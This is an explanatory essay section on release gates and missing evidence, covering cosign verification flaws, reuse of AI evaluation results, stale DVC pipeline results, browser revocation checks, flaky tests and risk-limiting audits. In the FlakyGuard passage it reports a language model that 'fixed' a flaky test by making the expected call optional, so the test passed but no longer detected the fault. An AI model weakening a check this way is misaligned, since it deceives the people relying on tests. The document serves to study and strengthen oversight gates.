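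A silent pass also occurred in cosign, a tool that signs and verifies container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. An *attestation* is a signed statement about an image, such as a list of its components. According to Debian's *CVE-2022-35929*, when a user asked cosign to verify an attestation of a particular type, it would report success even if the image had none of that type, as long as the image had an attestation of another type with a valid signature.

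OSV's *CVE-2022-35929* (2022), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an image that had an attestation of type "vuln" but none of type "spdx", yet passed a check for "spdx". MITRE's *False positive signature verification in cosign* lists all cosign versions before 1.10.1 as affected. As with Hill's deleted stamps, the signature check worked, but what the user wanted to verify was absent.

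Related faults appeared in cosign again in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026) warns that systems relying on cosign to reject attestations of the wrong type could trust them instead. Corgea, a security company, lists this flaw in *github.com/sigstore/cosign* under a title that attributes the false positive to a failure to parse the attestation's contents.

Another 2026 flaw involved Rekor, a public log of signing events. Cosign is supposed to confirm that a log entry refers to the same file, signature and key as the bundle it is checking. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* reports that, under certain conditions, Cosign accepted any valid entry. Someone with a stolen signing key could attach an unrelated entry to keep the key's owner from finding the forged signature in the log. The developers had fixed this flaw before, but according to GitLab it returned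 when they reorganized the code. Hill's method could have shown them beforehand whether any test would fail if those comparisons were removed.

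## A release gate that reuses earlier evidence

Like the log entries in the Rekor flaw, an old test result can be genuine and still belong to something else, such as an earlier version of the model.

Teams have good reason to reuse old results, because rerunning every check after every change is expensive and most changes can't affect most checks. Correcting a typo in the manual, for example, doesn't alter a model's accuracy. But if a team reuses a result after a change that did affect what was checked, the gate passes a version that nobody tested. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out conditions for safe reuse, built a gate that enforces all but one of them, and measured how often that one fails in public projects.

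### When an old result still counts

In their design, whoever runs a check signs a record of the result. The record remains valid for a new version of the system if all of these conditions hold:

- Every input that the check declares, such as a dataset or a model file, has the same hash as before.
- The system will run in the same context. A fairness result for one deployment does not cover another.
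- The policy that sets out the mandatory checks has not changed.
- The signer has the authority to certify that check. The team that built a model cannot sign its own robustness result.
- The record has not passed its maximum age.

An expiry date for evidence makes sense even if the system hasn't changed. A scan for known security flaws, for example, goes out of date because researchers keep finding new ones.

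The gate opens only if every mandatory check has a valid record that shows a pass. A missing record blocks the release, as does a valid record that shows a failure.

This gate reaches the same decision as rerunning every check if two further assumptions hold. Each check must declare everything that could change its outcome, and repeating a check on the same inputs must give the same verdict. The gate cannot confirm either assumption from the records.

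### Deciding what to rerun

A program called the planner chooses which checks to repeat. In simplified form, its formula is:

```
changed = everything that differs from the last tested version
D(k)    = everything that check k declares as an input

rerun check k               if changed and D(k) overlap,
                            or if the record for k has expired
rerun all mandatory checks  if changed includes an item
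                            that is in no D(k)
```

The planner finds `changed` by comparing hashes. `D(k)` can include the output of an earlier step, so a change propagates to later steps. The last rule fails closed. If nobody has declared a changed item, the planner cannot determine which checks it affects, so it treats all of them as affected.

Suppose a model must pass five checks, and a team replaces some of its training data and changes nothing else by hand. Training on the new data also changes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

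| Check | Declared inputs | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy scan | Training data | rerun |
| Accuracy | Weights, test questions | rerun |
| Fairness | Weights, test questions | rerun |
| Scan for software flaws | List of installed packages | reuse |
| Server access | Server settings | reuse |

The gate receives three new records and two old ones. If all five are valid and show a pass, it releases the model. If the planner had wrongly skipped the fairness check, the old fairness record would contain the hash of the old weights, so the gate would block the release.

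Suppose the fairness check compares error rates between age groups, and the next change is to the file that defines those groups. If the fairness check declares the file, the planner reruns that check. If no check declares it, the planner reruns all five. But if only the accuracy check declares it, the planner reruns accuracy and reuses the earlier fairness result, which was computed with the old age groups. The fail-closed rule doesn't prevent this because it applies only when no check declares the changed file.

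### Three gates and nine faulty releases

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared their full gate with two weaker ones. The first trusts the planner's schedule and does not examine the reused records itself. The second verifies signatures but not whether a record fits the version being released. They tried all three on nine releases that each gate should have blocked:

| Fault in the release | Trusts the planner | Signatures only | Full gate |
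|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skipped a check that needed a rerun | released | released | blocked |
| Evidence came from another deployment | released | released | blocked |
| Someone changed a failure to a pass after signing | released | blocked | blocked |
| Model team signed its own result | released | released | blocked |
| Evidence had expired | blocked | released | blocked |
| Policy changed after the evaluation | released | blocked | blocked |
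| Team declared a lower risk level than the true one | released | released | blocked |
| A mandatory check never ran | released | blocked | blocked |
| An undeclared input changed | released | released | released |

The planner-trusting gate let eight of the nine through, the signature-only gate six, and the full gate one. The planner-trusting gate blocked the expired evidence only because the planner had correctly rerun that check and the new run failed. All three gates released two sound versions and blocked a version that had actually failed a check.

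The signature-only gate accepted the model team's own result because the signature was authentic, even though the team had no authority to give it.

The same researchers designed the gate and the scenarios, so eight out of nine is not a detection rate to expect elsewhere. They did not test an attacker who controls an authorized signer. Saving time is little reason to use a weaker gate, since the full gate usually verified nine checks in under half a millisecond.

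The one release that got past every gate resembles the example with the age groups. The definition of the groups had changed, but the fairness check did not declare that definition as an input. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then examined real projects to find out how common such omissions are.

### A replay of 714 pipelines

Data Version Control (DVC) is a tool that divides a data project into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. Users list each stage's inputs, and DVC's *repro* command reruns only the stages whose listed inputs have changed.

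*February ’21 Community Gems* (O'Brien, 2021), a column that answers users' questions, explains that DVC doesn't detect edits to a code file that a stage's script uses but the stage doesn't declare. After such an edit, DVC returns the previous result with a message that nothing has changed. DVC works with any programming language and does not look inside the code, so its documentation asks developers to make each stage read only what it declares.

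DVC always runs a stage that declares neither inputs nor outputs, so in this respect an incomplete list of them is more dangerous than no list. In quiet mode, the command exits with code 0 whether all stages ran successfully or all were already up to date. A CI server that checks only the exit code can't distinguish a fresh evaluation from a reused one.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public code repositories with DVC pipelines. The projects were not commercial releases, and only 22 had five or more stars on GitHub. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would skip, then analysed the code to see whether a skipped stage depended on a script, an imported module or a configuration setting that had changed. They call skipping such a stage *stale reuse*.

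They also compared DVC's rule with stricter ones. The percentages of work below are relative to rerunning every stage at every commit.

| Rule for rerunning a stage | Stages run | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting software environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A declared input changed (DVC) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, or imported code changed | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
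| The same, or the software environment changed | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fail-closed rule for undeclared changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

DVC's own rule avoided 83.4% of the stage runs. But 218 of the 714 pipelines (31%) had at least one commit with stale reuse. Evaluation stages, which produce the evidence for a release, had the highest rate of stale results. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.0% for data preparation.

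Incomplete lists were much more common than stale results. In 66% of the checkable pipelines, at least one stage did not declare some of its own code. Most of these omissions were harmless and hard to notice because the undeclared file rarely changed without a declared one changing too.

Software developers have had this problem for a long time. *LaForge* (2021) cites a study in which more than two-thirds of the open-source programs examined had serious errors in their build instructions. The LaForge tool discovers dependencies itself, so developers don't have to list them.

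### What the fail-closed rule cost

The fail-closed rule still saved 45.3% of the work, but it ran more than three times as many stages as DVC's own rule. Many commits changed a code or configuration file that no stage had declared. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla report the total work that resulted, but not how many commits triggered a full rerun.

Automatically adding imported code and the software environment to each stage's inputs also reduced stale reuse to 0.4%, with fewer than half as many stage runs. This is a good reason to derive the inputs automatically and keep the fail-closed rule for whatever remains unexplained.

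Microsoft's Test Impact Analysis, which selects the software tests to run after a change, has a similar fallback. If a commit includes a type of file that it cannot analyse, such as a web page's style sheet, it runs all the tests. Microsoft (2017) called this good for safety but acknowledged that teams might want to adjust it.

Rerunning a random sample of reused stages was a weak substitute for better lists. In a simulation with a 10% sample, declaring each missing input when it was found removed at most 22% of the commits with stale reuse, because new files kept introducing new omissions. Switching to automatic lists after the first discovery removed up to 55%, compared with 87% for using them from the start.

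### How many stale results mattered

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen cases of stale reuse by hand. In 14, the change had plausibly altered the result. In another 22, there was a real undeclared input but the edit was harmless, such as an extra function that nothing used. The other four were errors by the analysis program. Applying the proportion of 14 in 40 to the whole replay suggests that about 1.2% of commits reused a result that a fresh run might have changed.

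One of the serious cases came from the Cook County assessor's office in Illinois, which publishes the pipeline it uses to estimate home values. In January 2024 a developer corrected the evaluation script, which had capped estimated values at 1 when it should have set 1 as the minimum. The script feeds statistics on how uniform and fair the assessments are. The evaluation stage did not declare the script as an input, so DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked only declared inputs would have accepted them.

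The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the project's 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers added each stage's script to its inputs. It found none in the next 141 commits. This supports the method fairly strongly, because the maintainers had made the repair independently. The result does not show that the office ever relied on outdated statistics, since someone may have forced a rerun by hand.

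The researchers also tried to rerun 40 flagged cases, twice on the old version and once on the new. Only three completed and gave matching results in both runs on the old version. In one of these, a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave, the new version produced different output. The pipeline's developers had added 13 items to a list of the customer data it should use, but the list was in an undeclared file. Most of the other cases would not run, often because of missing files or packages. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, so the 1.2% figure depends mainly on the researchers' reading of the code.

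### From data pipelines to safety tests

The replay probably overstates how much work reuse could save on safety tests. It counts individual commits, 18% of which changed only documentation, whereas a release usually combines many commits. It also counts stage runs rather than running time, and the one stage that has to rerun may be the slowest. Finally, most tests of a model's behaviour depend on its weights, so retraining invalidates nearly all of their results, as it did for three of the five checks in the example.

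The rates of stale reuse are harder to apply elsewhere. They are minimum figures for these pipelines, because the analysis misses files that a program finds only while running. Companies may list their inputs more carefully than students do, but tests of AI agents also have inputs that are easy to overlook, such as the memory and processing power available. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits on these resources than with the recommended limits strictly enforced.

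Fewer crashes explain part of that difference. With generous limits, the agent could also use methods that need more memory, such as installing large software packages. A record that identifies the model and the test questions but omits the memory limit could therefore appear valid even when the test would now give a different score.

Reusing a result also assumes that running the check again would give the same verdict, which may not hold for agent tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they selected. A model slightly below the passing threshold could pass by luck, and the gate would then reuse that pass until an input changed or the record expired. For such tests, it would be safer to store the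 average of several runs and reuse it only if it exceeds the threshold by a comfortable margin.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, already lets developers of the most advanced models reuse parts of earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". It defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and gives no test like the five conditions above.

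Under the same chapter, a developer should update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. A developer who uses this exception has to know that nothing relevant has changed, and many of the DVC projects got that judgment wrong.

Keeping the evidence current is also a practical problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that continuously updating safety cases for the most advanced models will require automation and tooling standards, as well as agreement on which data sources to trust.

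## What false alarms cost: browser certificate checks, flaky tests and missing ballots

A gate that requires complete, current evidence will sometimes block a sound release only because a server was down. If this happens often, people learn to bypass the gate or switch it off.

### How often a strict gate blocks a sound release

Suppose a release has to pass 200 checks, and each one fails to run 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A gate that fails closed lets a sound release through only if all 200 run:

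```
chance that all 200 run   = 0.999^200 = 0.819
chance of a false block   = 1 - 0.819 = 18%

with one independent retry per check:
chance of failing twice   = 0.001 x 0.001 = 0.000001
chance of a false block   = about 200 x 0.000001 = 0.02%
```

A failure rate that sounds negligible therefore stops nearly one sound release in five, and a single retry almost removes the problem.

Both results assume that the checks fail independently. If all 200 read from one database that is down 0.1% of the time, they fail together, and the gate blocks only 0.1% of sound releases instead of 18%. A retry a minute later hits the same outage, so the rate stays near 0.1% instead of falling to 0.02%.

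Real tests tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 24 Java projects whose test suites had each run 10,000 times, and found 810 *flaky tests*, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. Three-quarters belonged to clusters that failed in the same runs, which averaged 13.5 tests each. The researchers used error messages to trace 25 of the 45 clusters to network trouble and 14 to an outside service or library.

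In one project, two login tests failed in the same 8 runs out of 10,000. Independent tests with that failure rate would fail together about once in 1.6 million runs. Clusters of tests that failed together appeared in only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests, so some teams may be right to assume that failures are independent. The others need retries that wait for an outage to end or use a different server.

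### When to fail closed

Let *v* be the chance of a violation, given that the check did not run. Let *B* be the cost of a false block and *L* the loss from a missed violation. Then:

```
expected cost of blocking = (1 - v) x B
expected cost of passing  = v x L

fail closed if v x L > (1 - v) x B
that is, if    v > B / (B + L)
```

If a day's delay costs $1,000 and a faulty release costs $99,000, the threshold is 1%, so the gate should block whenever *v* is higher than that. The rule compares only blocking and passing, and a cheap rerun is often better than either.

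*B* and *L* are usually guesses, but sometimes the decision hardly depends on their exact values. Of the 145 builds that Xu's harness skipped, 144 were broken. Failing open on them would have made sense only if a false block did more than 144 times as much harm as a missed violation.

Estimating *v* is harder, because it depends on why checks fail to run. Let *p* be the share of releases that contain a violation, *s* the chance that the check fails to run on a sound release, and *t* the same chance for a release with a violation:

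```
v = p x t / (p x t + (1 - p) x s)
```

In this example, 2% of releases contain a violation (*p*), and the check fails to run on 0.1% of releases without one (*s*). If outages affect all releases equally, the check also fails to run on 0.1% of releases with a violation (*t*). The share of missing results that come from violations (*v*) is then 2%, the same as *p*, so a missing result is not evidence of a violation. But if half of the people responsible for violations can stop the check and do so, *t* is 50% and *v* rises to 91%.

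The choice of gate also affects *t*. A gate that fails open gives anyone with something to hide a reason to stop the check. Failing closed mostly removes that reason, so nearly all missing results come from ordinary outages. A year of harmless false blocks under a fail-closed gate therefore doesn't establish that a team could safely let such releases through, because doing so would restore the reason to stop the check.

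### A check that fails when it is needed

When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends it a *certificate*, a statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address, signed by an organization called a *certificate authority*. A thief who copies the site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the authority can *revoke* the certificate early. Browsers long relied on the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check whether a certificate had been revoked. The browser asks the authority's server and receives a signed answer, which typically stays valid for a few days.

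When browsers checked whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer, they ignored the network error and opened the page. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, described this behavior in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. He calls it "soft-fail" and the opposite policy "hard-fail", which correspond to failing open and failing closed. Clausing, in a note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, likewise described browsers as failing open by design.

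Browser makers had good reasons for this. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in on a secure page while it blocks all other traffic, including OCSP requests, so a strict browser could not open the login page. Requests also get lost on ordinary connections. A strict check would also make every site depend on its certificate authority's server. ImperialViolet (2011) warned that if an authority went down, it could take "huge sections of the web" with it. Attackers could shut down thousands of sites by flooding a single OCSP service.

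Langley objected that the lenient check gave almost no protection, and compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept traffic between the victim and the site. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot or a government that controls the country's cables can usually intercept the OCSP request too. If the attacker blocks that request, the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

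ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) extends the argument to attackers who can redirect a site's traffic but cannot interfere with the victim's OCSP requests. They can attach a saved OCSP response from before the revocation, which may still be valid for days. While they control the site's address, they can also obtain new certificates from other authorities, which revoking the old one does not affect.

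Browsers should not necessarily have failed closed, though. Suppose one connection in ten million is under attack, attackers always block the check, and 1% of ordinary connections get no answer either. A missing answer then raises the chance of an attack a hundredfold, but only to one in 100,000. By the rule above, blocking would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 100,000 times as much harm as a page that would not load. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dilemma that the check was nearly useless if it failed open, while making it fail closed would have blocked a great many harmless connections.

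Even successful OCSP checks slowed browsing, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, according to Langley. Each request also revealed to the certificate authority which site a person at a given internet address was visiting.

GRC, a critic of Chrome's policy, argued that the lenient check helps some people. ImperialViolet (2014) paraphrases the argument: a user may download an authority's full list of revoked certificates while nobody is attacking, and the stored list then protects the user later. This works only if the user downloads the list after the certificate is revoked and the stored copy is still current when the attack comes.

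Langley made an exception for signed programs. Failing open is much less harmful there, because the party under test has little influence over whether the check runs. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually can't block the check, because they don't control the victim's network.

### What replaced the live check

Chrome stopped making these requests by default in most cases. Google instead compiles a daily list of important revocations and sends it to browsers through Chrome's update system. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas with OCSP the attacker only had to block one request during the attack. Chrome's list is incomplete, however. Langley had hoped that certificate authorities would label the urgent revocations so that Google could leave out the administrative ones, but most did not.

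Firefox has since closed much of that gap. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that checks revocations on the user's computer, so no outside server learns which sites the user visits. According to Mozilla, the browser stores all revocations and needs only about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. The list is therefore routinely in place before an attack begins, whereas GRC had hoped users would happen to have one.

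Browsers could also fail closed without making a live request. In OCSP *stapling*, the website fetches a recent answer and attaches it to the certificate. If a certificate is marked "Must-Staple", the browser must reject the connection when the answer is missing, so the site is responsible for supplying it. Very few sites used Must-Staple. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that a "very small percentage" of its subscribers had requested such certificates. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) reports that none of the web host's active customers had one.

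Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The industry body that sets the rules for certificate authorities had made OCSP optional two years earlier (ISRG, *Replacing OCSP with CRLs*). *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and simpler infrastructure as another. At its peak in 2025, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Ristić (2025) judged in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that OCSP was not making anyone more secure by then. If so, Let's Encrypt was using a lot of resources to support a check that had no effect when it went unanswered.

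The other replacement is a certificate that expires so soon that revocation matters little. Langley suggested this in 2014, and Let's Encrypt made 160-hour certificates generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that because revocation is unreliable, a stolen key can leave many users exposed until the certificate expires, which can take up to 90 days. A 160-hour certificate limits that exposure to less than a week.

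| Method | How the browser gets current information | If the information does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| OCSP, soft-fail | Asks the authority during the connection | Page opens |
| OCSP, hard-fail | Asks the authority during the connection | Page blocked |
| Must-Staple | The site attaches a recent answer | Page blocked |
| Chrome's list | Regular updates | Browser relies on the list it has |
| Short-lived certificate | The site renews it every few days | Certificate expires, page blocked |

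A short-lived certificate fails closed, like test evidence with a maximum age. It avoids most of the disruption of a hard-fail check because a brief outage at the certificate authority doesn't affect users. A site that first tries to renew halfway through the certificate's 160-hour lifetime has more than three days to keep trying. A longer outage could still take many sites offline.

The new arrangement also depends on automatic renewal, and many sites still renew by hand, so Let's Encrypt has made the six-day certificates optional and does not plan to make them the default. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, gives the current default as 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

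### Flaky tests and ignored alarms

Software developers see every false alarm from their tests, whereas browser users never saw the missing OCSP answers. Many of these false alarms come from checks that could not run properly. If a test cannot reach a server, the test runner normally records a failure, so the gate fails closed by default. Figures for flaky tests therefore give some idea of how much disruption failing closed causes, although they also include tests that ran but gave unreliable results.

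Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported three rates for the company's tests:

- About 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result.
- Almost 16% of tests had some flakiness.
- About 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test.

Micco's average project had about 1,000 tests and could release only if all of them passed. At a rate of 1.5%, about 15 would fail even if the code were sound. If the failures were independent, a sound project would pass every test on the first attempt about once in 3.7 million tries. Requiring every test to pass was therefore unworkable without retries.

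In a later post, Google reported that about 63,000 tests had a flaky run in a single week, less than 2% of the total. This is not necessarily an improvement on 16%, because a test that is flaky once a month would appear in only some weekly counts.

Open-source projects have the same problem. Ge and Zhang (2026) collected 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects for *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*. Developers reran 52,610 of them, excluding builds that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval. About two-thirds of the rerun builds were flaky, meaning that at least one job both passed and failed on unchanged code. The median wait for a final result was two hours, compared with two minutes for builds that nobody reran. Of the flaky builds, 29% needed more than one rerun before the result changed, which is further evidence against relying on a single retry.

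Developers who see many false alarms may start to treat every alarm as false. In OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, developers can rerun a failed build by commenting "recheck". *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined almost ten years of these comments. Developers had used the command in 55% of the code reviews with a failed build, even though the project's guidelines included an instruction in capital letters not to rerun tests just to see what happened. The build eventually succeeded for only 42% of the rechecked versions. Some of the rest may have failed because of a long outage, but many developers had probably blamed the test system for a fault in their own code.

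The rechecks used 187 years of computing time. They did not let faulty code through, because code whose build kept failing stayed blocked. The greater danger is that someone overrides or dismisses a correct alarm. Micco writes that Google's developers commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests, and sometimes learned only later that a failure they had dismissed was real.

Other, less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. *Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) found that developers who encounter flaky tests more often may be more likely to ignore potentially genuine failures. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes developers who lose trust in their tests and merge features that contain real faults. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (2026) cites a study in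 which about 12% of builds had failures that were "actively ignored", though a project may have good reasons to ignore a particular job. None of these findings measures how many faults reached users because of false alarms.

In the 200-check example, suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are faulty and the gate correctly stops them all. It also stops about 178 of the 980 sound ones, so nine in ten alarms are false. If the team gets used to approving half of all blocked releases without checking them, 10 faulty ones go out. With independent retries, there would be hardly any false alarms and the team would have little reason to form this habit.

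### Retries, quarantine, budgets and overrides

Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, and then reports a failure only if the test fails three times in a row. If each run has a 1.5% chance of a false failure and runs are independent, the chance that any of 1,000 such tests falsely fails three times in a row is about 0.3%. But real faults can also be intermittent. If a bug makes a test fail one time in five, the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.8%, so the retries almost always hide the bug. They also delay the discovery of permanent faults. Micco gives the example of a 15-minute test that takes 45 minutes to report that the code is broken.

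Google also *quarantines* the worst tests. A program measures how flaky each test is, removes those that are too flaky from the release decision and files a bug report. This makes the remaining alarms credible again, but the gate now fails open for whatever the quarantined test used to check. Micco acknowledges that quarantine could easily mask a real bug. When a reader asked how often flaky tests had masked real bugs, Google (2016) replied that it kept no accurate count. Quarantine is safer if it ends on a fixed date and if the test still counts towards the number of checks due, so that the release record shows the gap.

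Repairing a flaky test is better when it works. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Uber that uses language models to fix flaky tests. Over six months, the tool produced fixes for 47.6% of the flaky tests it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8% of those fixes, so roughly a quarter of the reproducible tests ended up with an accepted repair.

An automatic repair can also turn a false alarm into a silent pass. One Uber test sometimes failed because it finished before a background task had made an expected call. A language model that saw only the test code changed the test to make the call optional. The test stopped failing, but it could no longer detect a missing call, which was its purpose. Rerunning it 1,000 times, as FlakyGuard does to validate a fix, would not have revealed this. FlakyGuard instead traced the call through the program and made the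 test wait for the background task.

An *error budget* fixes in advance how much failure a team will accept. Inspect's limit on errored samples works this way within a single run. For the gate with 200 checks, tolerating one missing check would cut false blocks from 18% to about 1.7%. However, someone able to stop a check could then choose which one goes missing, so the budget should exclude the most important checks and any that the party under test can influence. A budget for false blocks is less risky, because it limits false alarms without letting releases through with missing checks. For example, if false blocks exceed 1% of releases in a quarter, the team has to repair the test environment before adding more checks.

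Some releases, such as urgent security fixes, can't wait. A recorded override lets a named person release one version, for a stated reason, while the missing check remains in the log as "unable to determine". If the version turns out to be faulty, the team can find the decision. The number of overrides also shows how far people still trust the gate. Maipradit and colleagues could measure OpenStack's rechecks only because each one left a public comment. But developers kept rechecking even though their colleagues could see it, so a record alone probably does not restrain people. An override probably needs a second person's approval, or a follow-up that somebody actually carries out.

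### Counting a missing ballot as the worst possible one

Election auditors can fail closed gradually. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

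To draw a ballot at random, the auditors need a *manifest*, a list of the boxes and the number of ballots in each. Suppose the draw selects the 142nd ballot in box 89, but the box contains only 140, so the check on that ballot cannot run. Replacing it with another random ballot would be failing open, and would benefit an official who had removed the loser's ballots from the box. The strictest fail-closed response would be to order a full hand count, which would be very expensive if the cause was a single misfiled ballot.

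Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, recommend a course between these. Auditors treat a missing ballot as showing whatever would most weaken the case for the reported winner. In an audit that only tallies the sampled votes, the missing ballot counts as a vote for every loser at once, even if the election rules forbid such a ballot. In an audit that compares each ballot with the machine's record of it, the missing ballot counts as a vote for a loser that the machine recorded for the winner.

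In BRAVO, an audit method that Stark and two colleagues published the same year, the evidence for the reported winner starts at 1. If that candidate has 60% of the votes in a two-candidate race, each sampled vote for the winner multiplies the evidence by 1.2 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. At a 5% risk limit, the audit stops when the evidence reaches 20, which takes about 150 ballots on average. A missing ballot multiplies the evidence by 0.8, like a vote for the loser, and making up for it takes about 11 more ballots on average.

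The manifest may also omit ballots. Bañuelos and Stark add an imaginary box for them, so that the draw covers every ballot that might exist. Any draw from this box counts as the worst possible ballot. Auditors do not need to know how many ballots are missing, only the largest number that voters could have cast. Bañuelos and Stark prove that with this change the chance of confirming a wrong winner stays within the risk limit. Auditors do not also have to subtract the missing ballots from the winner's margin, because only those selected in the sample affect the audit.

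One of their examples has a manifest that lists 22,371 ballots. In the 60% race, the average workload would depend on the upper bound roughly as follows, if the auditors can find every listed ballot:

| Most ballots that could exist | Draws that find nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22,371 | 0% | About 150 ballots |
| 23,000 | 2.7% | About 230 ballots |
| 24,000 | 6.8% | About 850 ballots |
| 27,000 | 17.1% | Almost always a full hand count |

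In the last row, where the unlisted ballots could change the winner, Bañuelos and Stark recommend an investigation and a full manual check of the manifest before relying on statistics. The table also shows that carefully counting the ballots due saves a lot of work. The number of registered voters is an upper bound on the ballots due, but usually a very loose one. Counting the signatures in the poll books gives a much tighter bound.

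The researchers offer no statistical remedy when the manifest lists more ballots than voters cast, which may mean that somebody stuffed the ballot box. Their method also assumes that the paper ballots are the ones voters marked, and they call a risk-limiting audit without strong evidence of this "mere theater". *MERGE* (2024), a proposal for people who vote in person far from home, applies the same rule to paper ballots that arrive late or get lost in the mail.

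An AI evaluation could use the same rule if its test items are interchangeable draws from a large pool. The harness would count an errored sample as the worst possible result, then draw more samples until the evidence was strong enough to support a pass or a fail. It would need a stopping rule designed for repeated looks at the data, as BRAVO's is, because otherwise an evaluator could keep drawing until chance produced a pass. The method does not suit a gate whose checks each look for something different, because extra accuracy questions cannot replace a privacy scan that never ran.
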